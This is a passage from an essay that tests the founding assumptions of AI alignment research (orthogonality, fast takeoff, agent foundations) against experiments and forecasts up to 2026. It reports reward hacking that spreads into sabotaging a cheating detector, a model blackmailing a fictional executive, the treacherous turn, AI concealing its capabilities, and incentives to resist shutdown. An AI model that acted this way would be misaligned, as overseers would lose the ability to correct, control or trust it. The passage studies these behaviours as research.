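In all these studies, the researchers chose harmful data on purpose. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to normal development. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those cheats worked. After the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misconduct, although it still cheated.

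These experiments support the possibility claim, at least for present levels of ability. A few thousand examples can make a helpful model often give malicious answers while it keeps most of its knowledge. The experiments do not show that the model acquired a final goal in Bostrom's sense, because it gave acceptable answers most of the time and its malicious answers did not form a plan.

### Characters learned from human text

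The most promising explanation is that language models learn characters. A model that predicts text has to predict what many kinds of people would write, including doctors, liars and fictional villains. Further training selects one of these characters, or personas, to answer the user. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out this view in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), building on earlier accounts of language models as simulators or role-players.

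On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one character in a thousand is malicious. A malicious character would hide a flaw in the code half the time, and any other would do so one time in a hundred. Each hidden flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so two flaws raise its probability from 0.1 percent to about 71 percent. If a teacher has asked for the flawed code, any helpful character would supply it, so the example doesn't change the odds. Betley's controls fit this pattern, as does the effect of giving a model permission to cheat.

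More direct evidence comes from researchers at OpenAI, who found an internal feature of GPT-4o that was most active on text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a misaligned model. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by describing the telegraph as a recent invention. This result would not be expected from any theory of simple reward or random goals.

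Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge and need those values to judge what is relevant. Without them, an intelligence would face the frame problem, with too many possible consequences to consider and no way to tell which ones matter. This is a good argument that a capable model must represent human values, but the malicious versions of GPT-4o show that it need not act on them and can use its knowledge of what people care about to give harmful advice.

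This evidence weakens the majority claim the most. When training went wrong, the models came to resemble familiar human villains or the villainous machines of human fiction, rather than adopting random goals such as maximizing paperclips. That makes their failures easier to anticipate, and some of them easy to repair, but a model with a human villain's character and superhuman abilities would still be dangerous.

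The evidence on the training claim is mixed. As the founders feared, ordinary-looking training can produce broad misconduct that nobody intended and most experts did not foresee. But the goals involved are much less alien than the founders expected. Whether they stay that way may depend on the balance between learning from text and learning from reward. A model trained mostly to imitate people can draw on human characters, but far longer training on rewards for results, in tasks no person has ever done, could produce aims that no human character ever had. The experiments on insecure code cannot rule this out because they used short periods of further training.

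## The expectation of a sudden jump to superintelligence

The founders of alignment research thought AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days to months, probably inside a single project, before anyone else could react. This forecast, known as fast takeoff, made the rest of the founding framing urgent, because they expected hardly any chances to notice and retrain an AI with the wrong goals. People would have many such chances if the AI gained power over decades. Of the four ideas, fast takeoff is the easiest to compare with events.

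### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's formula

Irving John Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines surpassed people at designing machines (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). That conclusion assumes that each improvement is not much harder to find than the last, because otherwise a better designer would not speed up progress.

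Yudkowsky put numbers on the idea in 1996, as a teenager. Computer speeds were doubling about every two years. If AIs as capable as people took over the research and ran on the computers they designed, their first doubling would take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Physical limits would intervene first, but perhaps not until the machines were far more capable than people.

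A few years later he shifted the emphasis from hardware to software. He used the term "seed AI" for a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code. Such a program could improve without waiting for a new chip factory, and it could improve the abilities it used to find improvements. Human scientists, by contrast, have better instruments and methods than their ancestors but the same brains.

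In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom summarized the question in a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. At first people supply the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimization power grows as the system improves. He also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low at that point. An AI that had just learned to read properly could absorb a whole library, and if software had been the last obstacle, there would already be enough hardware to run the AI much faster. He concluded that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive.

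The formula is close to true by definition, since recalcitrance is whatever makes effort less effective. It becomes a forecast only when someone specifies how effort and recalcitrance change as the system improves.

### A growth law with one crucial number

A simple way to do that is to write

dI/dt = cIᵏ

where I is the AI's ability, c sets the time scale, and k measures how strongly present ability feeds into further progress. If the AI supplies all the effort, and effort is proportional to ability, then k = 1 means that recalcitrance stays constant. With k = 0.5 it rises with the square root of ability, and with k = 2 it falls as fast as ability rises. Yudkowsky's calculation of 1996 is a version of the last case.

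If I starts at 1 and c is 0.1, the solutions are I = (1 + t/20)² for k = 0.5, I = e^(t/10) for k = 1, and I = 1/(1 − t/10) for k = 2.

| | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| k = 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| k = 2 | 2.00 | 10 | infinite |

At t = 5, halfway to the end, the highest of the three values is less than 30 percent above the lowest, so someone with noisy measurements could easily mistake one curve for another.

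For every k above 1, ability becomes infinite at t = 1/(c(k − 1)). But if k is 1.1, that doesn't happen until t = 100, and at t = 10 ability is only 2.87, barely more than with exponential growth. Growth that slow leaves plenty of time for something else to stop it.

The value of k also determines whether a leader pulls away. If a second project follows the same curve one unit of time behind, the leader's advantage shrinks from about 10 percent towards nothing with k = 0.5 and stays at 10.5 percent with k = 1. With k = 2, the leader is twice as capable as the second project at t = 9 and eleven times as capable at t = 9.9. So a single dominant AI is a natural result if k is well above 1 and the second project cannot copy from the first.

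*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Hutter and Legg, credits Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, with the first discussion of this runaway growth in AI, in 1985. The equation leaves out everything except the AI's own ability. Real research also needs data, computers for experiments, and time for tests that can't be sped up. According to the paper, such limits usually make growth in finite systems level off into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows when this would happen in AI research, so most of the dispute about takeoff is about k and these limits.

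### Hanson's side of the 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson also expected drastic change. By his estimate, the world economy had doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial one, and a third change of similar size would bring the doubling time down to weeks or months. But he rejected the idea that it would happen in one place. Farming and industry made their inventors richer, but no village or factory outgrew the rest of the world, because others copied the new methods, traded for the products and added improvements.

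Hanson also disagreed with Yudkowsky about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of intelligence to matter most, while Hanson thought ability came mainly from content, a huge stock of modest skills and facts that no single team could build. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart set out to use better tools to build still better tools, a human version of self-improvement. The tools were valuable, but his team did not pull far ahead of the rest of the computer industry.

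Yudkowsky replied that economic history contains no example of a mind that rewrites itself, so its trends are weak evidence about how one would behave. He preferred two other comparisons. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, yet vastly more powerful. And in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the reaction died away as long as each neutron led on average to slightly less than one more. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. A tiny, smooth change in conditions had turned decay into explosive growth. In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about the returns on using intelligence to increase intelligence, and called it an open problem.

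An apparent test came in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and within three days was beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his view, because a simple design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson answered that a single game with fixed rules is a very small part of what people can do.

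Hanson's position matters to this history because it was a realistic alternative, as the second test requires. He published it in full on the blog where Yudkowsky was writing his best-known essays, several years before most people in the field had joined it. The founders were therefore choosing between two developed views when they favored a sudden, local jump, and an economist among them might well have chosen Hanson's.

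### Christiano's measure of a gradual takeoff

The alternative gained ground within the field after February 2018, when Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, set out the case for a "slow" takeoff, in which world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows by about 3 percent a year and so doubles roughly every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had.

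His main argument was that less capable but still very powerful AI would come before AI that could double output in a year. Many people are trying to build useful systems, so somebody will usually build a slightly worse version slightly earlier. If the best system could produce 100 percent growth, an earlier one should have produced perhaps 50 percent. He expected the gap between them to be years, not months or decades. This also means AI changes the world sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because large effects arrive before superintelligence does.

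Christiano responded to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting their ancestors for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear abruptly once it became advantageous. In his view, AI companies aim for useful abilities from the start, which leaves fewer large gains undiscovered.

Output is an awkward measure, though, because AI could improve steadily and have little effect on total output until it was nearly transformative, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI makes up 0.2 percent of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by about 5 percent in the first year and 20 percent in the second, and then more than doubles in the third. By Christiano's definition this takeoff is fast, because output doubles within one year without first having doubled over four,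 even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed at length in 2021 whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual, and tried to find predictions on which they differed. One concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, which suggests that people who expect gradual progress can underestimate its speed. But a DeepMind system had reached the silver standard a year earlier, and two rivals reached gold in the same month, as we would expect if progress were gradual across the industry.

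### What depended on speed

In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined which parts of the argument in *Superintelligence* assumed a discontinuous jump.

The chance that a single AI comes to dominate the world depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's head start. If that project is six months ahead, it finishes a one-week takeoff before any rival begins, but in a five-year takeoff it has capable rivals for nearly the whole time.

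The claim that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error also depended on a sudden jump. If systems pass through every level of ability, they should cause minor accidents before major ones. The same applies to what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Without a jump, less capable systems should attempt this first and fail. The demand for a complete solution in advance, which the founders used to justify putting the theory of ideal agents first, rested on these two claims.

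Other reasons for concern apply even if takeoff is gradual. Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, argued that if misaligned systems slowly take over the work of the economy, human values will slowly lose influence. One commenter on Adamczewski's analysis noted that this argument depends on the gap in ability between AIs and people, while a single AI's dominance depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best. It is less clear why people would not correct the problem early, but the commenter replied that a visible fault may still be hard to fix and that a flawed system may be useful enough to keep. Adamczewski also listed misuse, war between great powers and the erosion of values through competition, none of which requires a sudden jump. He thought these would rarely threaten humanity's existence.

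Adamczewski concluded that the arguments for working on AI risk had shifted. Several commenters thought he overstated this. Some early discussions on LessWrong were about whether an AI would keep its values while modifying itself, which has nothing to do with sudden growth. Some recent worries about arms races assume that a sudden advance would reward whoever moves first. One commenter said that some people already feared misuse in 2010 but nobody counted them as part of the community. Another thought that many people who prepared for a jump considered it less than 50 percent likely but too dangerous to ignore. These are fair corrections to an account of what people believed, but the conclusions of the best-known book still depend on the jump, as Adamczewski argued.

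A gradual takeoff also doesn't guarantee that researchers could correct their mistakes in time. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that in-between systems give researchers more than one try at alignment and might help to align their successors. In the comments, a critic imagined an algorithm that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The change would be continuous, but nobody would have time to use the systems in between. The essay's author replied that developers could still watch for warning signs and stop the training. The critic thought even a year or two would make little difference if the safety problems had no easy solutions and competition ruled out a pause. Another commenter added that an AI might deliberately hide how capable it had become.

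Garfinkel took a middle position in his interview with Lempel and colleagues. He compared gradual progress to climate change, which people can see coming and still handle badly, though surely better than if it had happened overnight. He also pointed out that by the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems may exist. On that view, there may never be an obvious moment when AI reaches human level and takeoff begins.

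### Progress in public view

Since 2019, companies have released a long series of language models, each somewhat more capable than the last. GPT-2 could write a plausible page of text, GPT-4 passed professional exams, and by 2026 models were completing long programming assignments and proving important theorems. Competitors usually matched each new level within a year or two. This pattern would be surprising if the crucial insight were still missing and one project were about to find it.

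The systems in between also failed in ways researchers could learn from, as advocates of gradual takeoff had predicted. When a model tried to blackmail a fictional executive or sabotage a tool for detecting cheating, researchers caught it and published the results. Successful deception would not appear in this record, so some models may have deceived researchers without being caught.

Progress was continuous, but it sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That was about when companies started to focus on reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

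Much of the progress came from better methods, not only bigger computers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's data on how well its models predict text and attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

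This partly vindicates Yudkowsky, who expected software to matter more than hardware. If algorithms can do so much, an AI that improves them does not have to wait for new factories. But Genewein and colleagues describe the improvements as mostly small changes that add up, rather than a few deep insights. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments used far less computing power than commercial models do, so the balance may differ for frontier models. Still, a large part of the gain came from data, which falls under what Hanson had called content.

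### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, and this has begun in a limited form. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff considered the most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check their reasoning.

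Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Capabilities grow through both better algorithms and more computing power. If each had contributed half, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this factor. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of this factor, or four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she puts the present requirement at around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

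The finding changed some forecasts sharply. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. After METR's report appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything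 before 2028.

The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when AI was too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from reasoning models, a year later. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computers for experiments. Once he counts those computers, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

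A second acceleration at OpenAI makes it less likely that nostalgebraist's explanation is complete. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 of the company's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that since February 2026 their errors in predicting text had been falling about seven times as fast as before. However, the text came from OpenAI's own code, so the models may have improved more on such text than in general.

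Whether the acceleration will feed on itself depends on a quantity researchers now call *r*, the modern counterpart of k. It is the number of times algorithms double in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If AIs do the research, a doubling in efficiency allows twice as many of them to run on the same computers, which doubles the effort. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and later if *r* is below 1. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how easily estimates of *r* can come out too high. Some algorithms work better the more computing power they have, so part of their measured gain comes from larger computers. In his hypothetical example, a gain of about 3.3 times shrinks to 2.5 times when computing power stays fixed. He thinks the real error is probably small, but only AI companies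 have the data to settle it.

A single change of pace is not enough to determine *r*, because it could be a one-time gain that leaves progress exponential at a higher rate. In a runaway process, the pace would keep rising while the supply of computers grew as before, and a year of data is too little to show that.

### One project or a whole industry?

The word "takeoff" covers two different events. Yudkowsky expected a single project to have an insight that others lacked, and its AI to far surpass everything else. Hanson expected something like an acceleration of the whole industry, in which many organizations gradually improve their systems and those systems help with the next round of improvements.

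The evidence up to December 2026 clearly favours the second. Both leading American companies have sped up, and they are close enough together to make the same discoveries. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Such a multiple discovery, of the kind Merton described, would be surprising if one company were far ahead. The proposals for slowing down also assume gradual change. Kaplan wrote that companies "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" in response to a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist that they agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after meeting a safety milestone. Such limits would be useless if AI could go from harmless to superintelligent in one step.

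A gradual takeoff can still be fast, and some of the people who argued for one now expect very little time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In another of Patel's interviews, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50 percent. If Christiano's scenario came true, the founders would have been wrong about how the takeoff starts but nearly right about how long people would have to respond.

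A continuous rise can also look like a jump to anyone who sees only part of it. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence about its own acceleration. If that practice continues while AI does more of the research, the intermediate systems will exist, but only a few hundred or a few thousand people will be able to learn from those systems' mistakes.

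## Why early alignment research went into the theory of ideal agents

If takeoff is fast, people have to finish most of the work of aligning an AI beforehand. From 2013, MIRI's researchers concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealized agents. They asked how such an agent should make decisions, how it can reason about itself, and why it should trust a smarter version of itself. Hardly any of this work involved an existing AI system. This approach followed fairly closely from the other three founding ideas, though it looked like a strange way to prepare for a dangerous technology.

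### From the premises to the agenda

Step by step, the reasoning was roughly this:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI will maximize the expected value of some utility function.
2. That function could be almost anything, and the AI will not correct it just by becoming more intelligent.
3. The AI will rewrite itself many times in a short period, too fast for people to check or reverse the changes.
4. The outcome therefore depends on whether the first version has the right goals and whether every rewrite preserves them.
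5. Testing cannot establish this, because the later versions do not exist yet and people may be unable to repair a failure.
6. So researchers first need a theory of how an agent can know that its successors will pursue the same goals.

The first three statements are the premises, and the agenda changes if any of them is false. If advanced AIs are not maximizers, there may be no single goal for the rewrites to preserve. If a system instead behaves well because of many habits it learned in training, the question is whether those habits carry over to new situations. If intelligence does correct goals, preserving the first version's goals would be a mistake, since a later version would have better ones. This is why Yudkowsky's designs of the late 1990s left the AI free to find its own goals.

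One argument for studying formal proof was that no other kind of reasoning seemed to give enough confidence in an AI that would rewrite itself a billion times. If each rewrite has a one in a million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that they have been corrupted rises from about 0.1 percent after a thousand unchecked rewrites to near certainty after a billion. The theory of ideal agents is much less urgent if takeoff is slow, because people can then examine each version and retrain it.

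The final step also assumes that a theory of idealized agents will apply to whatever people actually build, and that ordinary AI research is unlikely to produce that theory in time. Neither assumption follows from the other founding ideas, and most of the later dispute is about the first.

### What the 2014 agenda proposed

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, was the programme's main statement. It distinguished three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and making the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein gave the most space to the first because it offered the most questions they could work on at the time.

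"Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" focused on problems that were concrete enough for immediate progress, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment more than with AI in general, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI. It called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out because many computer scientists were already working on it.

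Soares and Fallenstein based their main argument against relying on tests on an experiment from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a search program design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent system to find stranger solutions, with much worse consequences.

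Soares and Fallenstein compared the theory they wanted to the theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a calculating machine's steps follow necessarily from one another and chess moves do not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can finish that search, but the description defines what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence, so that engineers could explain why a practical system should work and not just observe that it had worked so far.

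Early alignment researchers thought that people might reach superintelligence without a theory of ideal agents, by using "poorly understood heuristics", but that such a system would probably be impossible to align. The first claim has held up well, since companies have built very capable language models without a theory of how those models work. Whether a superintelligence built this way could be aligned is still an open question.

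### The Löbian obstacle

The best-known problem in the agenda concerns an agent that wants to build a smarter one. Suppose agent A is considering whether to switch on a successor, B, and acts only when it has proved in some formal system T that the action is safe. T might be standard axioms for arithmetic plus a description of the world.

1. B is smarter than A, so A cannot list everything B will do. If it could, B would not be smarter.
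2. A can read B's code, and proves that B takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
3. To approve B, A has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", for every action B might take.
4. A also reasons in T. So T itself has to prove, for each such statement P, that if T proves P, then P is true.

The fourth step is a problem even though A already relies on T. The German logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can prove P itself.

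The proof is short if we accept Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". If we add to T the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because if assuming "not P" led to a contradiction, T could prove P by contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. So assuming "not P" does lead to a contradiction, and T proves P.

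A can therefore trust B's conclusion about an action only if A can prove the same conclusion itself, which defeats the purpose of building B. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 1 = 2 and so be inconsistent.

An agent can approve its successor if it reasons in a stronger system than the successor does. Call the original system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀. If T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, an agent that reasons in T₂ can approve one that reasons in T₁, and so on. But each successor can then prove less than its predecessor, even though the agents are supposed to become more capable. An agent that starts with T₃ can have successors that use T₂, T₁ and finally T₀, and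 the last of these cannot approve another agent like itself. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

They also found partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions, in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify switching on the next without falling below a set level of strength. It also offers the more modest remedy of letting the second agent think but not act. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

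Another danger is that agents trust their successors too easily. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe this procrastination paradox as the opposite risk to the Löbian obstacle, and add that the existing results cover only limited kinds of agents, such as satisficers. This is a problem for the founding framing, because the agents that were supposed to make the theory necessary were maximizers.

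Critics questioned whether an agent needs this sort of proof. A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested that the first agent could require every successor to follow the same rule about proofs and pass it on. The agent would then check that its successor has the rule, without having to prove that the rule always leads to safe actions. But no successor could ever improve the underlying logic. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues more generally that an agent has to assume how probable various observations are and how reliable its memory is, so a proof about the outside world is no more trustworthy than a statistical calculation based on the same assumptions.

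Soares and Fallenstein knew that practical systems would reason with probabilities, but noted that many of the same obstacles had turned up in early attempts to combine logic with probability. More recent work gives some hope that the obstacle comes from insisting on proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers programs that would estimate quantities from heuristic arguments, and finds it plausible that such a program could trust itself, although nobody yet knows in detail how one would work.

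### Probabilities for mathematical statements

MIRI's most substantial mathematical result came from the related question of how to be reasonably unsure about mathematics. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as every mathematical truth does, in the sense that it cannot be false while "1 + 1 = 2" is true. So an ideal reasoner has to be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating anything.

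*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that thinks the statement 50 percent likely will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This resembles the argument that a dean can take money from an academic with inconsistent preferences, except that the trader, who takes the dean's place, has limited computing power.

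Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard and that many other good properties follow from it. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of pi, the algorithm learns to give each distant digit a 10 percent chance of being a 7. It often recognizes a pattern in mathematical statements long before it can prove those statements. It also comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference.

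That last property avoids part of the Löbian obstacle, but it concerns only what the reasoner believes and does not guarantee that its goals will survive a rewrite. The algorithm doesn't make decisions or choose what to think about. It wastes a lot of computing power, and most of the guarantees apply only after an unspecified and possibly enormous amount of time. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

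### Decisions, copies and off switches

Decision theory was another large part of the programme. The usual advice is to work out what would happen after each available action and choose the one with the best outcome. An agent that knows its own code has trouble following this advice because it will take only one action and may be able to prove which one.

Suppose such an agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent proved this absurd statement, it would take the $5, which would make the statement true. The second half would hold because logicians count any "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable,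 and an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

The same theorem can produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" were provable, both would find proofs and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable. Such a program still defects against one that always defects, so nobody can exploit it. These results assumed unlimited time to search for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended them to programs with limited resources.

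These are real theorems, but nobody found a general rule for working out what would happen if an agent did something it provably will not do. Soares and Fallenstein thought a complete theory of good decisions needed such a rule.

Corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, was closer to everyday safety. An agent that expects 10 points if it keeps working and 3 if someone presses its off switch has a reason to stop people from pressing it. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a bonus of 7 points when someone presses the switch, so that the agent gets 10 either way. But the agent then has no reason to keep the switch working or to build successors that have one. Soares and Fallenstein considered the bonus a partial solution. Thornley later addressed the same problem by proposing to train AI systems to have no preference about when they shut down.

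### Agents inside the world

By 2019, Demski and Garrabrant had reorganized these problems around the contrast between two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees on a screen and affects only with a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot model it fully, and she is made of the same material as it, so she can change herself and other things can change her.

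AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, acts on its world from outside. It considers only computable worlds, and no computer could run it, so none of those worlds contains it. Any real AI is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant identified four problems for such an agent: how to make decisions, how to model a world larger than itself, how to trust a smarter successor, and how to keep its own parts from working against each other. Their paper surveys open questions and proves no major new theorem.

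The fourth problem turned out to be the most relevant to modern AI. A training process searches through a huge number of possible networks for one that scores well. The network it finds might be an optimizer with its own objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer in 2019. If the training rewards good pizza, the network might end up with the objective of kneading dough. Langosco's experiment with the misplaced coin tested a prediction of this kind.

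Demski and Garrabrant also used a thought experiment to show why testing might never be enough. A program must print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe, but some programs print 1s for a very long time before printing a 0. If we cannot read the code, we can only watch the output, and no practical test could clear every program, because the longest possible wait before the first 0 grows faster with the length of the program than any computable function. This is a fair point about certainty, but it is less worrying in practice because it covers every possible program, including the most misleading ones, and we have no reason to think that training finds those.

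### Reasons and tastes

MIRI's researchers gave a serious defence of putting theory before practice. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) agrees that extensive testing is essential but says that people also need to understand why a system's search for solutions should produce only acceptable ones. It compares this understanding to probability theory, without which researchers could probably have made a lot of progress on neural networks but would lack the tools to understand what they had built.

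One reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI. He expected safety and capability to develop together, and said that even a primitive prototype had been immensely valuable to his own thinking about safety. He was proposing a realistic alternative at the time, although the prototypes available in 2014 were far from being able to deceive their developers.

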